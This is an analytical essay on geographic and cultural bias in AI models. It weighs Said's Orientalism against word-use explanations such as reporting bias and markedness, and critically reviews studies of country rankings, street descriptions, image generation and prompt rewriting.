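In early tests the model sometimes chose whichever country came first in the question, so the researchers asked about every pair twice, in both orders. For the countries, this meant 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per quality. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model rejected it both times, and scored nothing if the answers differed. Its total could range from −196 to 196. The researchers could not infer some answers from others, because the model could choose A over B and B over C but still choose C over A.

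In the university's press release, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, Kerche and Graham (2026) reported that richer regions, such as the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia, tended to rank highest. Much of Africa and the Middle East, and parts of Asia and Latin America, tended to rank lowest. For the question of where people are smarter, all the high-income countries were in the top band, along with China and India. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle, and Chad came last. East Asia's high ranking is the clearest departure from Said's division between the West and the Orient.

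The rankings also changed with the quality being ranked. France came first for artistic people and for bread, Iran for poetry and Costa Rica for "better vibes". North Korea was ranked as having the worst vibes and the stingiest people. According to Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego*, San Diego ranked in the top five of 91 American cities for relaxed and beautiful people but did badly for hard workers.

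The model produced similar rankings within countries, which a division between East and West does not explain. In Brazil, it rated people in São Paulo, Minas Gerais and the Federal District as the smartest and people in Amazonas and Maranhão as much less smart. In the United States, it rated people in New England and on the Pacific coast as the happiest and people in the Deep South as the unhappiest. In London, New York and Rio, it tended to rate people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods that were whiter, richer or both.

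Kerche and colleagues sorted what they saw into five kinds of bias:

- Availability bias favours places that are well covered by text that is easy to collect, most of it in English. The researchers suggest that this is why African breads such as kisra count for little.
- Pattern bias repeats the most common pairings of words, such as "smart Finns", whatever the evidence behind them.
- Averaging bias condenses many sources into one widely acceptable image, as when Iran becomes the country of Rumi and Hafez.
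- Trope bias recycles national clichés too mild for safety training to remove, such as Costa Rica's slogan "pura vida".
- Proxy bias replaces a vague quality with something countable. The researchers think venture capital stood in for "entrepreneurial spirit", which would help the United States and Israel.

These labels can describe a ranking, but they are too flexible to explain it. Western Sahara ranked last for musicians, supposedly because little text exists about its music. Nigeria ranked well for music despite patchy coverage, supposedly because a few stars dominate that coverage. Thin coverage can therefore be used to explain either a low rank or a high one. The researchers acknowledge that the five kinds overlap and that their reading is interpretive, since they did not correlate the rankings with any outside measure.

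### What a forced choice shows about ordinary answers

A ChatGPT spokesperson told Axios that forced-choice prompts do not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT, and that older models do not reflect how current ones behave. Both points have some merit, since few people ask a chatbot which of two countries smells worse, and GPT-4o-mini is now several generations old.

The method also magnifies small preferences. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.1. At temperature *T*, the software raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/*T*. A lean of 55 to 45 towards Germany therefore becomes (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and the model answers "Germany" 88 per cent of the time. With a lean of 60 to 40, it does so 98 per cent of the time. A country the model barely prefers in every pair can end up with nearly the same score as one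 it strongly prefers. The low temperature probably also explains much of the model's consistency, which was 97 per cent when the researchers repeated a question.

Earlier work shows how small such a preference can be. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of places around the world. The models rated the residents of each place from 0.0 to 9.9 for likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They gave low ratings to residents of Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia, and high ratings to residents of North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia. The ratings had rank correlations of up to 0.70 with infant survival, a stand-in for living conditions.

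GPT-4 Turbo seemed to be an exception, as its morality ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival. But when Manvi and colleagues calculated the average rating implied by the probabilities the model gave to each possible first digit, the correlation rose to 0.55. The model favoured healthier places, but usually by too little to change the rating it printed. The researchers' overall bias score, which also accounts for how widely the ratings vary and how often a model answers, was 0.01 for GPT-4 Turbo on morality and 0.77 for Google's Gemini Pro. Forcing either model to choose between places could still produce a clear ranking.

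About 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries in *The silicon gaze* ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for insults to individuals, such as "stupid", "ugly" or "lazy", and least common for safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to avoid judging people but not societies. That is plausible, but their figure combines refusals with cases where the model changed its answer when the order of the countries changed, and those cases may only show that the model had no preference.

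The researchers also asked ChatGPT an open question in its ordinary web interface, "What is the best country in the world?" Its long reply gave several criteria and no single winner, but all the countries it listed were rich and most were Western. One reply is weak evidence, but it suggests how a small preference could affect which countries appear as examples in normal use, even in a hedged answer. A forced choice is probably a fair guide to which places a model will suggest for a shortlist, but it is a poor guide to what the model will write when asked about a particular country, such as Chad.

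### Free descriptions of streets

In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied newer models without using forced choices. They showed 3,000 street-view photographs from around the world to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model described each photograph eight times in a short English paragraph, once with no cultural instruction and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. This produced 72,000 descriptions in total.

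The team used a program that converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the distance between two descriptions as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical texts have a distance of zero. For all three models, the neutral descriptions were closest to those written from the viewpoint of Europe and Northern America. The average distance was 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other six regions. This is evidence that the models default to the viewpoint of Europe and Northern America when the prompt names no culture.

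The default does not look especially English-speaking, however. When the team divided the world into 20 subregions, the two closest to the default were Northern America and Western Europe. The team followed the United Nations scheme, which puts France and Germany in Western Europe but Britain and Ireland in Northern Europe. A model asked for a Western European viewpoint may not follow the UN's borders, but the result does not support the idea that the centre excludes the French and the Germans.

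Oceania was one of the two most distant regions, at 0.180, although most of its people live in Australia and New Zealand. The label may explain this, since "Oceania" suggests Pacific islands to many English speakers. In a second task, the models scored the same scenes for qualities such as safety and wealth. The three viewpoints that changed these scores least were Northern America, Western Europe, and the subregion of Australia and New Zealand. Among the seven regions, the viewpoint of sub-Saharan Africa changed the scores most.

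All the prompts were in English, so Zhao and colleagues could not test whether the default changes when the user writes in Chinese or Arabic. The distances may also partly measure how much local colour a model adds. If a model mentions Africa in every paragraph when asked to write from an African viewpoint, but does not mention America when asked for an American one, the African descriptions will be further from the neutral ones. That would be markedness, in which one category is treated as normal and left unnamed while others are named and elaborated. It would not show that the model's neutral description of the street reflected an American view.

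The tone of the neutral descriptions does not fit a simple ranking by wealth either. Nine of the ten subregions with the least positive descriptions were in the Global South, but so were five of the ten with the most positive, including Middle Africa, the UN subregion that contains Chad. A model can apparently describe a region's streets warmly even when a related model ranks its people low for intelligence.

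### Flags, festivals and the claim about English

In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, a study of image generators, Zhao and Liu (2025) argue that Orientalism has shifted from a division between West and East to "English-language centrism", with only the United States and Britain at the centre. Their study suggests a hypothesis about text, but it is not evidence about what chatbots write.

Zhao and Liu generated 396 pictures with GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and NanoBanana, using prompts such as "women in China". The prompts covered 12 countries and 11 subjects, including students, cities, festivals and cuisine. Four AI models then coded each picture, and two human experts checked 67 of them.

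The coding produced five numbers: *F*, the prominence of a national flag from 0 to 4; *S*, which is 1 if the picture contains any symbol of state authority and 0 otherwise; *P* and *C*, the numbers of political and cultural symbols; and *M*, modernity from 1 to 5. Zhao and Liu combined them into two scores:

Political score = 0.4(*F*/4) + 0.3*S* + 0.3(*P*/*P*max)

Cultural score = 0.4(*C*/*C*max) + 0.3(1 − *M*/5) + 0.3(1 − *F*/4)

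Their index is the political score minus the cultural score. These are the averages for each country:

| Country | Index | Flag prominence | Cultural symbols per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.170 | 2.13 | 1.92 |
| United Kingdom | +0.024 | 1.84 | 3.17 |
| Australia | −0.241 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Brazil | −0.378 | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| France | −0.437 | 0.32 | 3.73 |
| Russia | −0.448 | 0.33 | 3.89 |
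| South Korea | −0.484 | 0.16 | 3.43 |
| Germany | −0.488 | 0.20 | 3.55 |
| China | −0.557 | 0.02 | 4.21 |
| India | −0.566 | 0.04 | 4.34 |
| Japan | −0.580 | 0.02 | 4.54 |
| Egypt | −0.637 | 0.00 | 4.67 |

France and Germany, two old centres of scholarship about the Orient, appear next to Russia and South Korea, but this result depends heavily on flags, which enter the formula twice. A flag raises the political score and lowers the cultural one, which together add 0.7(*F*/4) to the index. Under the coding rules it also sets *S* to 1 and adds to *P*. A central flag in an otherwise unpolitical picture therefore raises the index by more than 1, on a scale about 2 points long. The United States leads France by 0.607, and flag prominence alone accounts for about 0.32 of that lead, or 0.7 × (2.13 − 0.32)/4.

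Americans do display their flag often, on porches, in classrooms and at sports events, while Germans seldom do so outside football tournaments. An image generator that drew as many flags in Munich as in Ohio would be less accurate, but Germany's index would improve. Zhao and Liu did not compare the generated pictures with ordinary photographs from each country, which would have shown whether the generators exaggerate the difference.

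Zero is also not a neutral point on the index. A picture of a modern office in Lyon with no flag, political symbols or cultural symbols has a political score of 0 and a cultural score of 0.3, so its index is −0.3. Zhao and Liu interpret negative averages as a sign that culture dominates, but a country could get a negative average even if none of its pictures contained cultural symbols.

The coding rules also favour Britain by counting Big Ben as political and the Eiffel Tower as cultural. A description of London's famous sights therefore tends to raise the index and a description of Paris's tends to lower it, although tourists visit both for much the same reasons.

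Zhao and Liu acknowledge that they noticed the English-speaking split only after seeing the results. They then compared the United States and Britain with the other ten countries and reported a very small probability that the difference was due to chance. That calculation assumes that they chose the groups in advance, but they tested the pair that already stood apart, out of 66 possible pairs.

Australia is an awkward case for this view because its index is closer to Brazil's than to Britain's. Zhao and Liu suggest that its remoteness may outweigh its language, but they added this explanation for one country. The ranking is more favourable to the view, since the three mainly English-speaking countries take the top three places, which would happen by chance in only one of 220 random orderings. The pattern was found after the fact, but it would justify a new study with Canada, Ireland, New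 Zealand and Nigeria. India, which has a large English-language press, comes tenth.

When flags are excluded, the counts of cultural symbols partly follow the older division between East and West. Egypt, Japan, India and China have the most symbols per picture, and Japan's wealth does not seem to have lowered its count. The United States and Australia have the fewest, while Britain is close to Brazil. France and Germany have more than South Korea, so the division is not consistent. Still, the counts fit Said's argument better than they fit the view that the centre is now the rich English-speaking world.

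The difference between West and East also depended on the subject. Western and Eastern cities had almost the same average index (−0.459 and −0.473), but Western festivals scored +0.064 and Eastern ones −0.647. The coders counted every visible flag separately, so a few pictures of Fourth of July crowds could account for much of the gap between festivals.

### A line that was never single

Scholars in Said's tradition could reply that a hierarchy with many steps is not new. In *Nesting Orientalisms*, Bakić-Hayden (1995) described a division that people repeat at smaller and smaller scales. Asia counts as more Eastern than eastern Europe, the Balkans count as the most Eastern part of eastern Europe, and people within the Balkans rank one another in the same way.

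Her main case was Yugoslavia as it broke apart. People in Slovenia and Croatia, which the Habsburgs had ruled, distinguished themselves from those in the formerly Ottoman lands to the south and east. Ten members of the Slovenian parliament proposed a resolution on their country's "Central European character". Orthodox Christians in turn saw themselves as more European than the Muslims among them. A Serbian environment minister described problems with waste sites as an "Albanization of communal hygiene". Bakić-Hayden observed that people who had been treated as Eastern used the same idea against others.

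The historian Maria Todorova argued that Western writing about the Balkans, which she called balkanism, had developed separately from Orientalism because it presented the region as a mixture of East and West, not as the West's opposite. Bakić-Hayden accepted that this writing had its own vocabulary but thought it shared Orientalism's logic. Both scholars' work belongs to a literature that Hungarian Review's *Balkanist Discourse and Its Critics* describes as modelled on Said's study of the Middle East. Their dispute matters for language models because a region can be described condescendingly without being presented as the West's opposite, and a test that offers only "Western" and "Eastern" will miss this condescension.

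Image generators have produced something similar in pictures of South Asia. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh, who suggested prompts and discussed the results. Images generated for the prompt "South Asian family" showed clothing that Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants considered Indian. Pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates the struggle for Bengali, contained what participants recognised as Hindi writing.

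Participants said that prompts for Indian food, women and dance mostly produced images of upper-caste northern culture. One Indian participant spoke of "so many layers here of hegemonic cultures within South Asia". Qadri and colleagues warn that their study was not a systematic evaluation. Each participant saw pictures for only four or five prompts, and all the participants spoke English. The study shows that a region can have a local centre as well as a Western one, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

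Nesting can explain why a model might rank São Paulo above Maranhão, or use India to represent its neighbours. But São Paulo is also richer than Maranhão, so that result cannot distinguish nesting from a preference for wealth. Bakić-Hayden's account is distinctive because the hierarchy looks different depending on where the speaker stands. A fair test would ask for descriptions of Bosnia in Slovene, Serbian and Turkish, or from the viewpoints of people in Slovenia, Serbia and Turkey, and see whether the hierarchy changes. A single ranking produced in English cannot show this. Nesting also does not predict that France should look exotic, since western Europe is at the top of Bakić-Hayden's scale.

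### Wealth, English or volume of text

The existing evidence suggests that different things predict different rankings, and that wealth is the best single predictor of how models rate people's abilities. All the high-income countries were in the top band for intelligence in *The silicon gaze*. Manvi and colleagues found that infant survival predicted ratings of residents better than population density, built-up land or the brightness of lights at night, but they did not test English or the amount of text about each place. Richer places usually have more written about them, so part of the apparent effect of wealth could come from the amount of text.

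Wealth explains the rankings for taste and culture less well. The Arabian Peninsula, which contains some of the world's richest countries, ranked poorly for bread and artistic people, and Brunei, also rich, was at or near the bottom. The volume of text is a better candidate explanation for these rankings, especially for very small countries.

The volume of data also explains the South Asian defaults more easily than wealth does. Income per head in Bangladesh is close to India's, but India has about eight times as many people and appears far more often in film, news and photography. However, a model could default to India because most pictures labelled "South Asian" come from there, and still rate it poorly in a comparison with Switzerland.

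English has the weakest support as a separate cause. It cannot explain why the model ranks Mississippi below Massachusetts for happiness, or one London neighbourhood above another. Nigeria has a large English-language press but ranked no higher than the middle for intelligence, while China ranked near the top. English may still matter indirectly, by determining how much of the writing about a place gets into a model's training data.

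A better comparison would start with the country rankings that Kerche and colleagues have put online. For each country, a researcher could record income per head, how often a large public corpus mentions it and the share of those mentions in English. A regression could then estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant, separately for each ranking, such as those for intelligence, bread and safety. Countries that are high on one factor and low on another would be the most informative. Qatar is rich but has relatively little written about it, Nigeria is poor but often written about in English, and Japan is rich, but most text about it is in Japanese.

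Repeating the questions in other languages would also help. If the volume of text in the user's language matters, Brazil should rise when the questions are in Portuguese and Egypt when they are in Arabic. If wealth matters more, the order should mostly stay the same. Both tests would also need a measure of how the text describes each place, since North Korea gets a great deal of attention in English and still came last for vibes.

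## The view that patterns in word use are explanation enough

An estate agent advertising a flat in Zurich to Swiss buyers will probably give the floor area, the price and the distance to the tram. An English travel writer visiting Switzerland for a week will write about snow, cheese and wooden houses. The travel writer need not look down on the Swiss or want to govern them. Readers at home know what a flat is, so the writer describes what they don't know. A language model trained on far more English travel writing than Swiss property advertisements will then mention snow and wooden houses when it describes Switzerland.

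On this view, patterns in word use explain how models describe Lebanon, Egypt and Iran, without a theory of empire. Writers mention what is unusual to their readers, outsiders write much of the English text about most countries, and models reproduce the result. This explanation is simpler than Said's and makes a different prediction. If outsiders wrote most of a model's training text about a country, the model should describe that country by what sets it apart, even if the country is rich, Western and was never considered part of the Orient.

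### Why text leaves out the ordinary

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two examples from Gordon and Van Durme (2013). Grass is usually green, but people seldom write that it is. Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but the news mentions plane crashes far more often. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) explains reporting bias by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, a rule of conversation by which people say as much as the listener needs and leave out the obvious.

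The effect can be large. Suppose 5 per cent of the homes in a country are chalets, and foreign writers mention a home's type half the time when it is a chalet and one time in fifty otherwise. Out of 1,000 homes, the 50 chalets produce 25 mentions and the 950 other homes produce 19. Chalets then make up 57 per cent of the homes whose type is mentioned, more than eleven times their real share, although no writer has said anything false.

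People pick up the same distortions from language. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research showing that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the incomplete colour information in what sighted people say. A one-sided picture of a place is therefore weak evidence that the learner is prejudiced.

However, reporting bias may matter less for the largest models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models such as PaLM and GPT-3 on the typical colours of objects. Smaller models had exaggerated the bias in their training text, but very large ones could overcome some kinds of it. If size removes the bias, current models should no longer mention chalets too often.

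They might not, for two plausible reasons. A large corpus will contain the statement that grass is green, but few English texts describe an ordinary living room in Tampere. The task also matters, because a model might answer correctly that most Swiss people live in flats and still choose a chalet when a user wants a vivid scene. Such a model would have learned both the facts and writers' habits about which facts to mention.

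### The group that needs no label

Markedness began as an idea about grammar. Linguists call the English plural "books" marked because it adds an ending to the singular "book". Later scholars applied the idea to social groups. American texts, for instance, often state a person's race only if the person is not white.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, turned this into a way of measuring stereotypes. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from five ethnic groups and three genders, many of them in the first person. They looked for words that were significantly more common in the descriptions of one group than in those of white people or men. For Middle Eastern people, these words included "olive", "headscarf", "traditional" and "religious". In GPT-4's descriptions, one white man mentioned that he burns easily and needs sunscreen, while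 a Middle Eastern character had hair that moved "like the swirling sands of the desert".

The descriptions were very positive, with GPT-4's averaging 0.83 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1. Cheng and colleagues linked the Middle Eastern and Asian word lists to Said's argument that romantic images can also set people apart.

The word-use explanation has trouble accounting for their comparison with human writers. They found that the models' descriptions contained more words from a published list of American stereotypes about Black and white people than descriptions American volunteers had written from the same prompt. If a model only reproduced ordinary usage, it should be about as stereotyped as ordinary writers. A defender could answer that one model's writing varies less than that of a crowd of people, and that the comparison did not involve foreign countries. The method also requires the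 researcher to choose the unmarked group in advance, so it could not have shown that the models treat a different group as the default.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied 110 countries and regions instead of ethnic groups in *CULTURE-GEN*. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B openings such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and collected 100 continuations for each nationality on each of eight topics. They counted two kinds of marker. The first was the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine", and the second was an explanation in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", which implies that the reader is not Algerian.

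With Mistral 7B, markers were rarest for English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries. They were more common for Asia, the Middle East and much of Africa, but also for eastern Europe and the Baltic states. Few people consider Estonia part of the Orient, so this pattern fits the idea that models mark whatever their usual readers know least about. It would also fit Bakić-Hayden's nested hierarchy.

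East Asia is the most informative case, because it had few explanations in brackets but was among the most marked regions overall. The brackets are probably missing because English-speaking readers already know what sushi is, but familiarity does not explain why a model would still use the word "traditional". Nearly all of GPT-4's continuations about clothing for several Asian and African regions contained that word or the name of the culture. The prompt asked what a neighbour was probably wearing, and most Japanese people wear suits and jeans, though a writer describing a kimono can reasonably call it "traditional" to distinguish it from those clothes.

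The narrator's position shows a similar asymmetry. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in one of ten countries, and used another model to judge whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. Depending on which model wrote the interviews, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 5 to 21 per cent of those set in the United States and 73 to 94 per cent of those set in Papua New Guinea.

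In a preliminary test, Wan and colleagues added relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit to ChatGPT's prompts, and the gap did not shrink. It should have shrunk if the models wrote this way because they lacked information, so the result counts against the simplest version of the word-use explanation. However, an English Wikipedia article about Papua New Guinea may itself have an outsider's point of view.

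Instructions about fair interviewing narrowed the gap, mostly by making the reporter sound like an outsider everywhere. With the most elaborate method, the share of ChatGPT's American interviews with an outsider's tone rose from 0 to 80 per cent. The outsider's stance therefore looks more like a writing convention than a lack of knowledge. Because the sample included no second Western country, such as France, alongside the United States, the study cannot show whether models write as outsiders about all foreign countries or only about non-Western ones.

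Models can also add American norms to answers unrelated to the United States. In *Location Not Found* (2026), models gave the correct local answer and then added unrequested American norms in 17.5 per cent of responses on average. They made explicit comparisons with the United States in only 1.4 per cent. The American norms were an unstated default, as markedness predicts for the group that needs no label.

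### What counts from the corpus can explain

The simplest claim about frequency is that a model names a country about as often as its corpus does. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, tested it on ten models, including GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX. They used 955 prompts along the lines of "I live in", and compared the probability the model gave each of 127 countries with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Their measure of erasure is

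Erasure = Σ *p*(true) × ln(*p*(true) / *p*(model))

The sum includes only countries whose true share is more than three times the model's probability. A country with 6 per cent of English speakers and a model probability of 1 per cent would add 0.06 × ln 6, or about 0.11.

GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini fell below the threshold in all ten models.

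Schwöbel and colleagues measured an erasure score of 0.46 for GPT-NeoX against population figures. When they replaced those figures with counts of how often each country appeared in the model's training corpus, the score fell to 0.08. The corpus also scored 0.46 against the population figures, so the model had reproduced the corpus's imbalance almost exactly. The researchers point out that they established a correlation, not a cause, but this is about as good an account as one could expect of how often a model names a country. It does not explain what the model writes after naming Nigeria, or why the corpus mentions Nigeria so little.

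Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) addressed the first of these questions in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*. They used OLMo-7B, a base model whose training corpus anyone can search, and collected 300 continuations about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 nationalities. To decide whether the model had learned a link such as that between biryani and India, they divided the number of documents that closely connected the two by the number that mentioned biryani. If India's share was far higher than other nationalities' shares, they classed the link as memorised.

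By this test, the model had memorised 46 per cent of the distinct foods it named and 26 per cent of the clothes. Nationalities mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Squaring these figures suggests that document counts account for roughly 45 and 29 per cent of the variation in the rankings, which leaves more than half unexplained in each case.

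The memorised items also accounted for only about 4 per cent of the model's responses on food and less than 1 per cent of those on clothing. Most responses used words such as "chicken", "shirt" and "jeans", which the model gave for more than half of all nationalities. Mexico was an exception, with distinctive food in about 42 per cent of responses, while Trinidad had none.

This result is surprising for both sides. The model mostly described the least familiar peoples as wearing jeans, whereas a follower of Said might expect them to get the most exotic descriptions. Frequency alone seems to produce bland text about rarely mentioned countries and stock images of often mentioned ones. It does not easily explain why GPT-4 gave whole regions "traditional" clothing. Post-training may be partly responsible, although the two studies counted different things.

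### When a quirk of spelling looks like bias

Some apparent favouritism towards the West has a more mundane cause. Earlier research had found that models working in Arabic preferred Western names and foods even where the context was clearly Arab. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) investigated why, using a list of 58,086 foods, places, people and other items in both Arabic and English.

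In one test, Llama 3.3 70B had to find the place named in a short text. In Arabic, it identified 95.6 per cent of Western places but only 80.7 per cent of Arab ones. When the same texts were in English, it identified 99.9 and 98.6 per cent, so the gap fell from about 15 points to 1.3. A general preference for the West should have appeared in both languages.

Many Arab places and dishes have names that are also ordinary Arabic words. Makloube is a dish, but the word also means "flipped". Western names spelled out in Arabic letters rarely have a second meaning. Arab names can also match words in other languages that use the Arabic script. For example, the name of a town in Morocco is also the Persian word for "weight".

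Tokenisation makes this worse, because tokenisers usually merge the most frequent strings of letters into single tokens. If "makloube" becomes one token, the model receives the same input for the dish and the adjective and can distinguish them only by the surrounding words. Naous and Xu found that models did worst on Arab places that were single tokens, and that very large Arabic vocabularies increased the problem. More text about a place does not always help. Accuracy also dropped for names that appeared more than a million times in a large web corpus, because many of these were common words.

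Finding a place name in a sentence is a very different task from describing the place, and Naous and Xu left stereotypes in generated text to future work. The models also still did poorly with Arab food and drink in English when they had to choose which item fitted a context. But the study is evidence that a gap between Arab and Western items can come partly from the spelling of Arabic.

### A rewriting step that adds snow

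The strongest evidence for the word-use explanation comes from prompts that language models rewrite for image generators. Some commercial systems pass a user's request for a picture to a language model, which expands it into a longer description. The image generator works from this description, which users often never see. When the request names a country, the description is direct evidence of how the model writes about that country.

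Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected revised prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. The revisions turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a scene with the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in front. They changed "a person doing sports in Egypt" to a runner beside the Nile with pyramids on the horizon, and added snow-dusted buildings to "a lawyer in Finland".

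The team began with 280 everyday subjects, 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, work, politics and advertising. They submitted each subject once in English with no country, as a baseline, and once for each of 31 contexts, each pairing a country or territory with a language. For example, Switzerland appeared in German, French and Italian, and Finland in Finnish and Swedish. This made 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts for each system.

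#### Two scores

The first score measures markedness with the same distance that Zhao and colleagues used for descriptions of streets, here between two rewritten prompts:

Markedness = 1 − cos(*e*(baseline), *e*(context))

Here *e* is the vector for each text. The team averaged the score over all the subjects for each context.

The second score measures flattening, the use of the same few words whatever the topic. The team listed the words the rewriter had added for each context and gave each word a score that rises with its frequency in that context and falls with its frequency elsewhere. Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary whose score is above a threshold. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the ten highest-scoring words. Then

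Flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Suppose a rewriter adds 500 different words to prompts about a country, and 100 of them pass the threshold. Prevalence is then 0.20. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 252 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.90. The flattening score is (0.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.55.

#### Finland and Switzerland

The United States was the least marked context in all three systems, with scores from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain and then Germany. Middle Eastern and North African contexts were among the most marked, but the most marked was Finland in Finnish, which reached 0.47 with DALL-E 3.

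Flattening was worst for Switzerland and the Nordic countries. The Swedish-language context for Finland scored 0.55 with GPT-Image, and all three Swiss contexts scored above 0.48 in every system. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. Some Arabic-speaking contexts were heavily marked but only moderately flattened, which means the rewriter changed the text a good deal but reused the same few words less often.

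These are the five most distinctive words for some of the contexts in DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts:

| Context | Most distinctive added words |
|---|---|
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket |
| Britain | decker, double, jack, telephone, Victorian |
| Germany (German) | timber, pretzel, beer, stein, Gothic |
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine |
| Switzerland (German) | Alps, chalet, Alpine, snow, lake |
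| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya |
| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | desert, abaya, thobe, dune, shemagh |

The word-use explanation roughly predicts this result, which is hard to derive from Said's theory. Switzerland is rich, Western and popular with English-speaking tourists, and the rewriter presents it as picturesque scenery.

The exact ranking is less reliable. Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence together with high spread indicates flattening, and that they chose an ordinary average to penalise unbalanced scores. But an ordinary average does not penalise them, since 0.20 and 0.90 give the same result as 0.55 and 0.55. A geometric mean, the square root of the product, would reduce the first pair to 0.42. The Swiss and Nordic contexts are very unbalanced, with prevalence of 15 to 22 per cent and spread of 77 to 96 per cent, so their place at the top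 depends partly on the formula. Still, spread alone is close to what most people would mean by flattening, and it is very high in these contexts.

The team also removed the names of countries, cities and landmarks before counting, but kept regional terms such as "Nordic", which is hardly a stereotype when applied to Finland. The top of the ranking also covers few countries, because Switzerland supplies three of the 31 contexts and Finland two.

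Outsiders don't always invent these words. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), an international survey, people named the Alps as an essential marker of French culture and Neuschwanstein Castle as one of German culture. But someone who names the Alps when asked about culture would probably not mention them when describing a lawyer. The rewriter's mistake is using such images where they are irrelevant.

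It may do so because a user who asks for a living room in Finland presumably wants the picture to look Finnish, and an accurate description of a sofa and a television would not achieve that. A chatbot's answer to a question about Finnish housing doesn't need to evoke Finland in this way, so the flattening scores may overstate how often snow appears in ordinary answers.

#### Tracing the pictures back to the text

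Stereotyped pictures could come from the rewriting of the prompt or from the image generator. To separate these two causes, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two image generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Another model then described the pictures, and the team compared the descriptions.

With Flux, the word "union", usually from the Union Jack, appeared in 12 per cent of the descriptions of British pictures made from original prompts and 40 per cent of those made from rewritten ones. For Australia, "desert" rose from 0 to 14 per cent. Because the same generator made both sets of pictures from the same subjects, the rewriting must have caused the difference. India was a partial exception, because the generators produced bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts.

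The main test covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and only one rewriter. In a smaller test on Switzerland, rewriting an English prompt added items such as lederhosen and fondue. No such test covered Egypt or Saudi Arabia, the cases that matter most for Orientalism. Some flattening scores for pictures are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the word counts are better evidence.

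#### The language of the prompts

The team wrote the baseline prompts and those for the United States, Britain and Australia in English, but wrote the Finnish and Egyptian prompts in local languages. Part of Finland's distance from the baseline could therefore come from the change of language. GPT-Image also returned about half of its rewritten prompts in other languages, and the team machine-translated these back into English before measuring them. The design favours the United States by an amount that cannot be determined from the markedness scores.

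The language of the prompts is unlikely to explain everything. Germany was less marked with German prompts than Australia and India were with English ones. The most distinctive words for India, including "kurta", "sari" and "rickshaw", were also much the same in English and Hindi.

But it may well explain some of Finland's score. *CULTURE-GEN*, which used only English prompts, found the Nordic countries among the least marked. It used older models and counted particular markers instead of measuring distance, so the two results are not directly comparable. A better design would submit all 31 contexts in English and add, in each of the other languages, a baseline prompt that names no country. If a Finnish-language baseline request for a living room already produced birch trees, the default would depend on the user's language rather than always being American.

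### What "desert" costs and "chalet" does not

A follower of Said can accept all these figures and reply that the same degree of flattening harms some people more than others. A Swiss engineer loses little if people associate Switzerland with chalets, and the Swiss tourist industry sells the same image. A Saudi engineer may be harmed more by the words "desert" and "Islamic", because readers already connect such words with backwardness or danger, and because governments have acted on those connections. For similar reasons, Cheng and colleagues hold that markedness cannot be separated from power.

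This is a serious point about consequences, but it doesn't by itself refute an explanation of causes. The same writing habit could produce both words, and history outside the text could make one of them more harmful. To show that the word-use explanation is incomplete, a critic needs to find something in the text that it doesn't account for.

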